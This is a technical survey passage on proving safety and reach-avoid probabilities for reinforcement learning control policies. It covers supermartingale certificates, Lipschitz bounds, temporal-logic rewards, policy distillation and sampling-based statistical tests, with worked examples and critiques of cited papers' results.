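Here L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If the state moves by τ, the action moves by at most L_π τ and the next state by at most L_f (L_π + 1) τ. The average of V at the next state therefore changes by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ. The remaining 1 in the formula accounts for the change in V(x).

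In the running example, L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5. With the cap at 6.25, L_V is 2/0.16 = 12.5, so K is 31.25. V falls by at least 0.1719 on average, so τ can be up to 0.0055. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 is fine enough, and 142 points cover both sides from 0.3 to 1. The formula overestimates K because it adds the effects of the state and the action, when the policy actually counteracts changes in the state. A direct calculation gives a constant of about 15.6, half as large.

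When a check fails, the verifier sends the failing points to the learner as counterexamples. The learner trains again with these points in its loss, and the verifier uses a finer grid in the next round. The loop ends with a proved certificate or, when time runs out, with the output "Unknown".

### The first results, and whose policy they verify

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two state variables and continuous actions. For each task, they report the highest probability they could prove within three hours. They compared the method with a simpler one that first finds a ranking supermartingale and then works out what it implies about safety.

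| Task | Ranking supermartingale, safety added afterwards | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% |

The comparison shows that training for reaching the target and avoiding the unsafe set together helps, but the absolute figures are less impressive. In the linear task, the starting states lie next to the target, and the noise never moves the first state variable by more than 0.01 or the second by more than 0.005. A push of 0.2 towards the target takes every starting state into it in one step, regardless of the noise. The best possible probability is therefore 100%, and the shortfall of 6.7 percentage points reflects the difficulty of finding and checking a certificate.

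They describe their method as the first to give reach-avoid guarantees of this kind over an infinite horizon for general Lipschitz systems. Cauchi and colleagues had already used interval models to handle infinite horizons in the narrower case of linear dynamics.

A second experiment used policies trained with only a fifth as much reinforcement learning. The loop ran once with the policy fixed, learning only V, and once learning both V and the policy.

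| Task | Policy fixed | Policy and certificate both trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Failed after 10 rounds | 96.7% after 4 rounds |
| Collision avoidance | Failed after 9 rounds | 80.9% after 3 rounds |
| Inverted pendulum | Failed after 7 rounds | Failed after 7 rounds |

The definition of a RASM and its proof apply to any fixed policy, and Žikelić and colleagues say that their algorithm can verify one. But it verified none of the three policies as given. Their true success probabilities are not reported, so the policies may not have been good enough. The positive results are for policies that the learner could alter. An engineer who uses the loop must deploy the policy it produces, which may earn a lower reward than the original because the loss contains no reward term.

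### Splitting a long task into short ones

A long task needs a complicated certificate. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues divide such a task into shorter reach-avoid tasks and learn a policy and a RASM for each (*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, 2023). The target of one subtask is the starting set of the next. Each RASM's bound holds for every starting state, so wherever the system enters each target, multiplying the bounds gives a bound on the probability of completing the whole task.

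Their test is a floor of nine rooms separated by walls. A robot starts in one corner room and has to reach the opposite corner without touching a wall, while random disturbances affect its movement. A policy trained with PPO for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the original method found no certificate.

The compositional algorithm treats the rooms as points on a graph and searches for certificates for moves between them, with a time limit of four hours per move. It proved nine moves, with probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%, and joined three of them into a complete route with a proved probability of 33.0%. That figure is consistent with moves proved at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, whose product is about 33%.

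A one-in-three guarantee is too weak for most uses, but better certificates for the individual moves would make the approach much more useful. Raising the guarantee for each move from 95% to 99.99% would raise the guarantee for ten moves in a row from about 60% to 99.9%.

Žikelić and colleagues also show that a RASM proves slightly more than the original theorem states. For every RASM V, there is some γ below 1 such that V shrinks on average to at most γ times its value at each step. If the system can move by at most Δ in one step, V can rise by at most L_V Δ, so a trajectory needs roughly N = (λ − 1)/(L_V Δ) steps to climb from 1 to the unsafe level λ. Because V shrinks on average during those steps, the bound on the probability of failure improves from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ.

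The paper illustrates the gain with γ = 0.99, Δ = 0.1 and L_V = 5. For λ = 100, the proved probability rises from 0.99 to 0.99866. But those values can't occur together on the paper's floor plan, because with L_V = 5, V needs a distance of almost 20 to rise from 1 to 100, and the floor is only 3 units wide. In general, N can't exceed the number of steps the system needs to get from the starting set to the unsafe set. If a wall is 0.4 away, N is at most 4, and γ = 0.99 reduces the failure bound by about 4%, much less than in the illustration. The improvement isn't available for Gaussian noise, which puts no limit on the size of a step.

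### Why high probabilities are expensive

A RASM has to climb from at most 1 on the starting set to at least 1/(1 − ρ) on the unsafe set. If the sets are a distance d apart, its Lipschitz constant is at least

(1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/d.

A large Lipschitz constant requires a fine grid, so the cost of checking grows rapidly as ρ approaches 1. Badings and colleagues avoid much of this cost by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. The logarithm only has to climb from 0 to log(1/(1 − ρ)), so the minimum falls to

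log(1/(1 − ρ))/d.

The table shows both minimums for a distance of 0.6, which separates the starting and unsafe sets in the running example.

| ρ | Minimum Lipschitz constant, RASM | Minimum Lipschitz constant, logarithmic RASM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 165 | 7.7 |
| 0.9999 | 16,665 | 15.4 |
| 0.999999 | About 1.7 million | 23.0 |

A logarithmic RASM is at most 0 on starting states and at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) on unsafe states. The third condition becomes

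log(average of exp(V) at the next state) ≤ V(x) − ε,

for every x outside the target where V(x) is below log(1/(1 − ρ)). This is stricter than asking for V itself to fall on average, because the exponential gives extra weight to rare high values. It has to be, since the proof works by showing that exp(V) is an ordinary RASM.

The running example has the logarithmic RASM V(x) = 5(x² − 0.16) = 5x² − 0.8, which is at most 0 for |x| ≤ 0.4 and at least 4.2 for |x| ≥ 1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2, the left-hand side of the condition is 2.083x² + 0.255 − 0.8. V(x) exceeds this by 2.917x² − 0.255, which is at least 0.007 outside the target, so the condition holds. The proved probability is therefore 1 − exp(−4.2), or about 0.985. The bound on the failure probability is 0.015, less than a tenth of the 0.16 obtained with V(x) = x²/0.16.

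This improvement comes from a better-shaped certificate, which we could also have written as an ordinary RASM, exp(5x² − 0.8). The logarithm makes the certificate easier to check because, for |x| ≤ 1, the logarithmic version has a Lipschitz constant of 10, while the exponential version has one of about 670.

### A relative error instead of an absolute one

The ordinary check subtracts the same amount, τK, at every grid point. K has to be large enough for the steepest part of V, near the unsafe set, but the verifier must also subtract τK near the starting set, where V is about 1 and can't fall by more than 1. If V is instead the logarithm of the certificate, moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most τK, which multiplies the certificate's value, exp(V), by at most exp(τK). The allowance for error is then proportional to that value, so it is small where the value is small.

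Badings and colleagues give an example with ρ = 0.9999 at a grid point where V is 5, so exp(V) is 148.4. Suppose that K is 20 and τ is 0.001. The logarithmic check requires the average of exp(V) at the next state to be below exp(5 − 0.02), or 145.5. The ordinary check on exp(V) would use a constant of 20/(1 − 0.9999) = 200,000 and require the average to be below 148.4 − 200 = −51.6, which is impossible for a positive function. To match the limit of 145.5, it would need a grid more than 60 times finer in every dimension. (The printed example gives the larger constant as 20, but its results fit only if the smaller one is 20.)

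A second improvement concerns the Lipschitz constants of the networks. Computing the smallest valid constant exactly is intractable, so verifiers use upper bounds. The usual bound multiplies the largest effect of each layer. Take a small network with

h₁ = ReLU(4x − y), h₂ = ReLU(−x + y), output = h₁ + 2h₂.

Changing x by 1 changes the two neurons by at most 4 + 1 = 5 in total, and changing a neuron by 1 changes the output by at most 2, which gives a bound of 5 × 2 = 10. Weighting each neuron's change by its own effect on the output gives a tighter bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, because the factor of 2 applies only to the neuron that changes by at most 1.

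Badings and colleagues then use the fact that ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|. For the half without the absolute value, the layers combine into the linear function 2x + y, whose constant is 2. Averaging 2 and 6 gives 4, which is exact for this network because the output is 4x − y wherever only the first neuron is on. On the networks in their experiments, the calculation took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a specialised solver, produced a first bound in 0.5 seconds that was 40% larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than theirs.

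The verifier also refines the grid only where it helps. If V breaks a condition at the grid point, smaller cells can't fix that, so the verifier returns a counterexample. If only the stricter version of the condition fails, the verifier splits that cell and chooses the new size based on how badly the check failed.

### Results up to 99.9999%

Badings and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of the original method, on the same computer with a high-end graphics card. The policy and certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They ran each test ten times with a limit of 30 minutes, and counted the test as a success if at least eight runs finished. The four-dimensional drone test was a preliminary experiment with a longer time limit. The times exclude the initial training of the policy.

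| Task | State variables | Highest ρ, original method | Highest ρ, with both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | None | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | None at 0.9 or above | 0.999999 (454 s) |
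| Planar robot | 3 | None | 0.9999 (400 s) |
| Drone | 4 | Not reported | 0.9999 (up to 90 minutes, 5 of 10 runs) |

Most of the gain came from the logarithms, which alone were enough to certify a probability of 0.999999 on three of the four tasks with two state variables. The better Lipschitz bounds alone certified 0.9 on the pendulum and 0.99 on collision avoidance, but no probability on the harder linear layout, which puts an obstacle between the start and the target. Certifying 0.999 or more on that layout required both improvements.

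The new method also needs little extra time as ρ rises. Proving 0.999999 for the pendulum took less than twice as long as proving 0.8. For the planar robot, however, the method proved 0.9999 but failed at 0.999999.

The noise in all these tasks is mild. It follows a triangular distribution with hard limits, and in the harder linear layout it shifts the position by at most 0.01 per step. Under such noise, a worst-case analysis might prove that some of the policies succeed with certainty. Proving a 99.9999% success probability would be more informative under Gaussian noise, where every policy has some chance of failing. No certificate can prove that figure for the running example, because its true success probability from x = 0.4 is about 99.992%.

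Another test started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C) for between 10,000 and a million steps. The method still usually proved a probability bound of 0.999999 on the tasks with two state variables, but neither choice of training settings worked for every policy. Several pendulum policies failed with one choice. All of them succeeded with the other, but some policies trained for a million steps failed on the harder linear layout and on collision avoidance. Verification tended to be slightly slower for policies that had trained longer, which Badings and colleagues suggest can be a sign of optimizing too heavily for reward.

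The learner updates the policy along with the certificate, although the title of their paper refers to policy verification. They acknowledge that updating both effectively solves the synthesis problem. The test with four algorithms therefore shows that the method can start from many different policies, but not that it can verify each one without changing it.

### Reusing a certificate after a change

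A certificate depends on the dynamics, so any change to the system could make it invalid. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) considers changes that affect only a known part of the state space, such as a water spill on a warehouse floor. It assumes nothing about how the system behaves there afterwards.

Their method treats the changed region as if it were unsafe. If m is the lowest value of the certificate in the region and m is at least 1, the guarantee becomes

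new ρ = the smaller of the old ρ and 1 − 1/m.

The average decrease still holds everywhere outside the region, because it depends only on a single step from each state. The formula also gives the best result that the same certificate can prove for every possible change. In the worst case, the system never leaves the region once it enters, so V no longer decreases there.

Suppose the dynamics of the running example change wherever |x| ≥ 0.8. The lowest value of x²/0.16 in this region is 4, so the guarantee falls from 0.84 to 0.75. With the exponential certificate exp(5x² − 0.8), the lowest value is about 11, so the guarantee falls from 0.985 to 0.909. A change that affects the starting states just outside the target would leave no guarantee, because the certificate is below 1 there.

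In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a robot moves between two rooms with a proved success probability of 0.88. After an obstacle appears in a different room, the original certificate no longer proves 0.88 but still proves 0.70 without new training. They report that reusing certificates takes about a thousandth of the computation of starting again. Reuse is particularly useful for a task with many subtasks, where a local change may leave most certificates unaffected and the robot may be able to take another route.

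### What the method needs, and what a failure means

The guarantee depends on a model of the system, and the verifier needs the model's equations of motion, a Lipschitz constant for them and the distribution of the noise. Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise if its components are independent, while Badings and colleagues require bounded noise. Both assume a bounded state space. A RASM for a model learned from data would be a guarantee about the model only, like the bound of Wicker and colleagues.

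The verifier also has to check a grid, so its work still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The cells must also get smaller with each extra variable, because the distance used with the Lipschitz constants adds up the differences in all the variables. If every variable lies between −1 and 1 and τ is 0.01, a uniform grid needs 40,000 cells for two variables, 27 million for three and 25.6 billion for four. Local refinement avoids most of these cells when the check passes by a wide margin, but none of these tests has more than four state variables. The number of action variables matters less, because the policy fixes the action at each grid point.

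A failed search gives no lower bound and no evidence that the policy is unsafe. The policy may fall short of ρ, the learner may have missed a certificate that exists, or the verifier's grid may have been too coarse. A counterexample is a state where the proposed certificate violates a condition, but the policy may still behave well there. The upper bound from an interval model, by contrast, can prove that a policy fails the requirement.

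## Guarantees from learning and sampling

A verifier needs the system's equations of motion and the distribution of its noise to check a reach-avoid supermartingale. Reinforcement learning needs neither, because it learns by running the system and observing the results. Several methods derive guarantees from the same kind of observation. They handle continuous states and random transitions, and some also handle continuous actions, but their guarantees are weaker than a sound bound for every starting state.

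### From a formula to a reward

Designers usually write rewards by hand, but *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) derives the reward from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas combine statements about single states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Like PCTL, LTL can express the reach-avoid requirement. It can also describe longer tasks, such as a drone photographing a field and then landing on its pad without touching a building.

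An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks progress by reading which statements are true at each step. The drone's automaton has four states: no photo yet, photo taken, landed, and failed. If the drone touches a building, the automaton moves to "failed" and stays there.

The learning program then works with pairs (x, q), where x is the state of the system and q is the state of the automaton. After an action u, the next x still comes from the transition kernel T, and q changes according to what is true at the new x. The program needs q because the right action above the landing pad depends on whether the drone has taken its photo, which x doesn't record. The pairs form a larger MDP, but the program never has to build it, since it can store the current q and update it after each step.

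Some tasks never end, such as a patrol in which a robot must visit areas A and B repeatedly and never enter area C. For such tasks, the automaton accepts a run only if the run keeps returning forever to certain sets of automaton states, here one set for A and one for B. If every visit to A earned a reward, the robot could keep collecting rewards by staying there. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore reward A once and do not reward it again until the robot has also visited B.

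They tested this task on a 5 × 5 grid. Their limit-deterministic Büchi automaton needs three states, which gives 75 pairs of grid cell and automaton state. An earlier method used a six-state automaton and 150 pairs. The new method found the same trajectories in 50 iterations instead of 600.

"Eventually stay in the target forever" is harder to track, because nothing in a finite run shows that the final stay has begun. The automaton therefore includes a jump that the learning program can choose as an extra action. After the jump, leaving the target counts as failure, so the program learns to jump only when it can stay there.

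The reward also needs a suitable discount. Suppose that each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A policy that always crashes after five rewards then collects 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the total for an endless patrol. A policy that patrols forever with probability 0.4 and otherwise crashes at once collects 40% on average, so the program would select the policy that always crashes. With a factor of 0.99, that policy collects only 5%, and the program would correctly select the other one.

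*LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022), which describes a software tool, warns that users must tune the discount carefully. The tool applies the discount only at steps that earn a reward, so a slow, safe route is not penalized for taking longer than a fast, risky one.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wicker and colleagues distinguish *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* from their own work because its guarantees are asymptotic, and its theorems for finite models support this. The two main ones concern Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with a value for every state and action. Under the first, if some policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm finds one in the limit, but a policy counts as satisfying the formula if it does so with any probability above zero. Under the second, which is stronger, the policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises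 the probability of satisfying the formula.

The "certificate" in this work is an estimate of that probability. The program counts how often each action leads to each next state, estimates transition probabilities from the counts and applies value iteration to them. On a grid with 1,600 states, where the robot's moves did not go as intended 15% of the time, the final estimates matched those of the model checker PRISM.

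But the convergence result does not bound the error at any given time, and a rare disaster may not yet appear in the counts.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) extend the approach to environments where the labels are also random, such as whether a person is in a room. States and actions are finite, and the policy again maximises the probability of satisfying the specification asymptotically. They also respond to a published counterexample to their earlier reward scheme, arguing that it does not account for the fact that the discount factor may equal one.

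The 2022 tool paper makes a slightly stronger claim for finite models. Because these have only finitely many deterministic policies, learning must settle on an optimal one after finitely many steps. This adds little in practice, since nobody can tell from the training data whether this has happened yet.

Guarantees are weaker still for neural networks. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* includes a version for continuous states that uses a separate network for each automaton state, but no theorem covers this version. According to the paper, theoretical guarantees are not possible in general for such state spaces. The tool paper does claim guarantees for neural networks, but describes them as valid "only asymptotically".

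The evidence for the neural version comes from simulated missions in which a Mars rover has to reach sites of scientific interest without entering dangerously high ground. The rover can move in four directions or stay put, and each move covers a random distance of up to 2 km. In one region of about 457 by 323 km, it learned from 7,168 samples and succeeded in 99% of 100 test runs. In a second region, it learned from 2,680 samples and succeeded in 98% of runs. A method that divides the map into cells as it learns did equally well at a resolution of 0.4 km but needed three to four times as many samples, and at 2 km it never succeeded.

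From 99 successes in 100 test runs, we can be 99% confident that the rover's success rate is at least 93.5%, averaged over landing sites. This bound depends only on the test runs, so it would be the same however the policy was trained.

Wicker and colleagues also cite the 2019 paper as a method with continuous actions, but that paper defines the set of actions as finite. The 2022 tool allows continuous actions through DDPG, a neural algorithm, but gives no bound for any policy that training produces.

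### Learning on a grid with a known error

One way to strengthen the result is to learn on a grid with a known error bound, as in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020). The learning program treats the continuous system as a finite MDP whose states are grid cells. It samples the transitions between cells, so it doesn't need a table of their probabilities. A theorem bounds the difference between the finite model and the continuous system over a fixed horizon.

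The error comes from both the grid and learning, but the theorem bounds only the grid error. The learning error goes to zero in the limit, as it does for any finite model. A user can conclude that training will eventually bring the policy to within a known distance of the best achievable probability, but cannot tell how close the policy is at any given point in training.

The method is also not entirely model-free, because its error bound requires a Lipschitz constant for the transition kernel. The basic Lipschitz bound requires 60,500 cells for the running example, so trying each of ten actions 1,000 times per cell would take 605 million samples.

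### Distilling a policy into a finite model

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) start from a trained policy and learn an encoder, a neural network that assigns each continuous state to one of finitely many codes. They also learn the transition probabilities between codes and a simpler policy that chooses actions based on the code. A model checker can analyse the resulting finite model, but how closely that model matches the environment still has to be established.

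To measure the mismatch, take a state and compare the true distribution of the next code with the model's distribution. Let L be the average distance between the two (total variation distance, which lies between 0 and 1) over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Let D be the average difference between the true discounted probability of reaching the target and the model's figure. If the discount factor is γ, one step of the recursion gives

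D ≤ γD + γL, so D ≤ γL/(1 − γ).

The first term carries over the difference from the next state, and the second adds the mismatch from the current step. With γ = 0.99, D is at most 99 times L. A mismatch of 0.001 therefore gives an error of up to 0.099, and a mismatch of 0.01 gives a useless bound of 0.99.

The true distribution is unknown, so L has to be estimated from samples. For each observed transition, the method computes 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next. The average is an upper estimate of L. Limiting the sampling error to 0.001 with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 million independent transitions. The resulting bound is probably approximately correct (PAC).

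The estimate works well only if the next code is nearly predictable. If two next codes are equally likely and the model is perfect, L is 0 but the estimate is 0.5. Larger code regions can hide some of the noise, but they make the model less accurate in other ways.

A user can conclude that the model checker's answer for a discounted probability under the distilled policy is, on average, close to the true value. If D is at most 0.099, the answer is off by more than 0.5 in less than 20% of the states the policy visits. The original policy has no guarantee. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), by the same three researchers, trains the finite model differently and distils policies up to ten times faster, and its models are generally more accurate.

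*RAVE* also deals with unknown transitions and with policies that choose actions at random. It approximates both so that existing verifiers can handle them, and it reports safety guarantees at runtime on three reinforcement learning tasks.

### Testing a policy with sampled runs

The simplest guarantee comes from running the finished policy many times. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) gives each run a score that is negative if the run breaks the safety rule and higher for better performance, then records the worst score in N independent runs. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, a new run has a probability of at least 1 − ε of scoring at least as well as that worst run.

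To see why, rank all possible runs by score and mark off the best 1 − ε of them. The claim can be false only if all N sampled runs fall within the marked part, since a single run from outside it would lower the worst score enough to make the claim true. Each run falls within the marked part with probability 1 − ε, so all N do with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. (Ties in the scores can only help.)

If all N runs are safe, the probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most ε with this confidence. The table shows how many safe runs in a row this bound requires.

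| Limit on failure probability (ε) | Runs for 99% confidence | Runs for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.0001 | 46,050 | 138,149 |

Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9999% only triples the number of runs, but making the limit ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many.

Krasowski and colleagues use the test at two points in training. They begin with a trusted policy for a wheeled robot that must dodge a moving obstacle by turning in a prescribed direction. They add random disturbances to the policy's actions and confirm that it remains safe. Reinforcement learning then replaces the random disturbances with chosen ones of the same maximum size, so that the robot reaches the goal faster. Finally, they run the test again on the learned policy.

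The second test is necessary because the learned policy can choose twenty actions in a row that are all close to the upper limit, which random disturbances would almost never produce. In training, the robot's actions did move towards the limits.

With 50 runs and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 92.3%. The worst score was 0.276 for the trusted policy with random disturbances and 0.221 for the learned policy, so every run was safe. Over 200 runs, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.76 for the undisturbed trusted policy to 0.78. This is not surprising, because the disturbances could change the robot's speed by only 2 millimetres per second.

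This guarantee does not require equations, a Lipschitz constant or access to the network's weights. States and actions can be continuous, and the noise can have any distribution. How the runs were drawn limits what a user can conclude.

The starting states come from a uniform distribution, so ε is an average over them, as in the method of Ma and colleagues, and can hide a dangerous region. If the policy always crashes from a corner that makes up 0.5% of the starting region, there is a 10% chance that 459 runs will all miss it, and safe runs don't show where the failures are.

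The test runs also have to be new, not ones already used to choose the policy. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of passing a test that requires 50 runs without a failure. If an engineer trains ten such policies and tests each one, there is a 55% chance that at least one will pass. Runs from a simulator support conclusions only about the simulator. A run of finite length can't show that a robot stays safe forever.

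### Conformal prediction for whole runs

Conformal prediction, which Ma and colleagues use to calibrate a learned model, relies on a similar ranking argument. If a new run comes from the same source as N old ones, each of the N + 1 runs is equally likely to be the worst. The new run is therefore worse than all the old ones with probability at most 1/(N + 1), which is 0.22% for 459 old runs.

The 0.22% is lower than the 1% in the table, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.22% is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn, including unlucky ones that make a poor policy look good. The 1% in the table applies to the policy under test, with a 1% chance that the sample was one of the unlucky ones.

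The aim in stochastic reachability is usually a tube around a predicted trajectory that contains the real one with high probability. If each of 50 steps has its own margin that holds with probability 0.99, the whole run is guaranteed only a 0.5 probability of staying inside the tube, because the 50 error probabilities may add up. Scoring each run by its largest error at any step avoids this loss. The 99th percentile of these scores is a margin that holds at every step in 99% of the runs.

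The choice of score affects how useful the tube is. If the prediction in the running example is the noise-free trajectory from x = 0.4, a margin that covers all 50 steps with probability 0.99 is about 0.86 on each side. After one step the prediction is 0.2, so the tube extends to 1.06 and overlaps the unsafe set.

Dividing each error by the standard deviation for its step solves the problem. The margin is then about 3.72 standard deviations, the tube never extends beyond 0.95, and the system stays safe with probability at least 0.99. Checking directly whether each run enters the unsafe set would give a tighter bound, since the true probability of failure is below 0.001. The tube is more useful when the obstacles may change later, because the same tube can be checked against the new ones.

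### Why sampling copes with high dimensions

The formula 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ does not depend on the number of state variables, so adding variables does not change the number of runs needed for a given guarantee, whereas it does increase the number of cells in a grid. Each run takes longer to simulate with more variables, though usually not exponentially longer.

Sampling has an advantage because it estimates one number, the average failure probability, while a grid method computes a bound for every cell. The advantage disappears if sampling must provide the same detail. For a grid with 100 million cells, the basic approach needs about 2,300 safe runs from each cell, or 230 billion in total, for all the bounds to hold together with 99% confidence. Each bound would still apply only to the average over its cell, so a small dangerous area within the cell could go undetected.

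### Learning the probability itself

Some methods train a neural network to represent the probability of success at every state, which would remove the need for a grid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) presents a method that learns the highest achievable probability of staying safe. The method also limits how much extra risk each new policy may take, with the aim of keeping the system safe during training.

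Suppose the current policy fails with probability 0.05 from the starting state, the limit is 0.10, and a run lasts 50 steps on average. Spread over 50 steps, the spare risk of 0.05 is 0.001 per step. Define L(s) as the current policy's failure probability from state s plus 0.001 for each expected remaining step, so L is 0.10 at the start. A new policy is acceptable if, from every state s, its probability of failing on the next step plus the expected value of L after that step is at most L(s). As with a supermartingale, its failure probability from the starting state is then at most 0.10.

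The set of states known to be safe can only grow from one policy to the next. However, the proof assumes finitely many states and actions and no approximation error. For continuous problems such as controlling a robot arm, Huh and Yang use neural networks and replace the limit on L with a penalty for exceeding it, so training may violate the limit.

Hoshino and Nakahira train a network on the problem of a drifting car. They first turn the products in the reach-avoid objective into the sum of rewards that standard reinforcement learning needs. To do this, they add the remaining time to the state and freeze the system as soon as it enters the target or the unsafe set. The only reward is 1, given if the system is in the target when time runs out. With no discount, the expected total reward equals the reach-avoid probability.

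In continuous time, this probability also satisfies a partial differential equation. Training begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and gradually adds a penalty for violating the equation and its boundary conditions. A theorem bounds the network's error by the size of these violations. For the probability achieved by the learned policy, the bound limits error both above and below, so in principle it could rule out an overestimate.

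It is hard to calculate a numerical bound from this theorem in practice. The bound contains a constant that is known to exist, but Hoshino and Nakahira do not calculate it. Training also measures the violations at sampled points, and a worst-case bound derived from their average becomes very loose in high dimensions. If a function on a box with sides of length 1 changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and has an average of 0.001, it can have a peak of about 0.03 in one dimension and about 0.5 in eight. The theorem also assumes noise in every state variable, but the road's friction, which is one of the car's state variables, stays constant during each run.

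Their first experiment shows that small violations of the equation and its boundary conditions don't guarantee a good policy. The system has one state variable, which drifts at a speed the policy chooses between −1 and 1, with random noise added. The variable has to reach 2 within two units of time. The best policy's exact probability of success is known, and is 0.63 when starting from 0, for example. When they trained on the equation and its boundary conditions alone, six of ten attempts ended with a nearly trivial function and a poor policy, although the measured violations were no larger than in the four successful attempts. The combined method succeeded in all ten attempts.

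For the eight-dimensional drifting car, Hoshino and Nakahira compared the network's values with success rates from simulation. The mean squared error was 0.0657 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0586 for the combined method after 15 million updates. The second figure is equivalent to a root-mean-square error of 0.24, and an error of that size would turn a true probability of 0.7 into 0.46 or 0.94. The improvement came mostly from states far from those the original policy visited, while ordinary reinforcement learning was more accurate in states closer to them.

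A function this inaccurate can't certify a policy, but it can help a tester choose where to sample. If it gives a low probability for some starting state, the tester can check whether the danger is real with a few hundred runs from that state, and the number of runs needed is the same in eight dimensions as in one. States where the function is too high are the main concern, because a tester who relies on it would have no reason to sample there.
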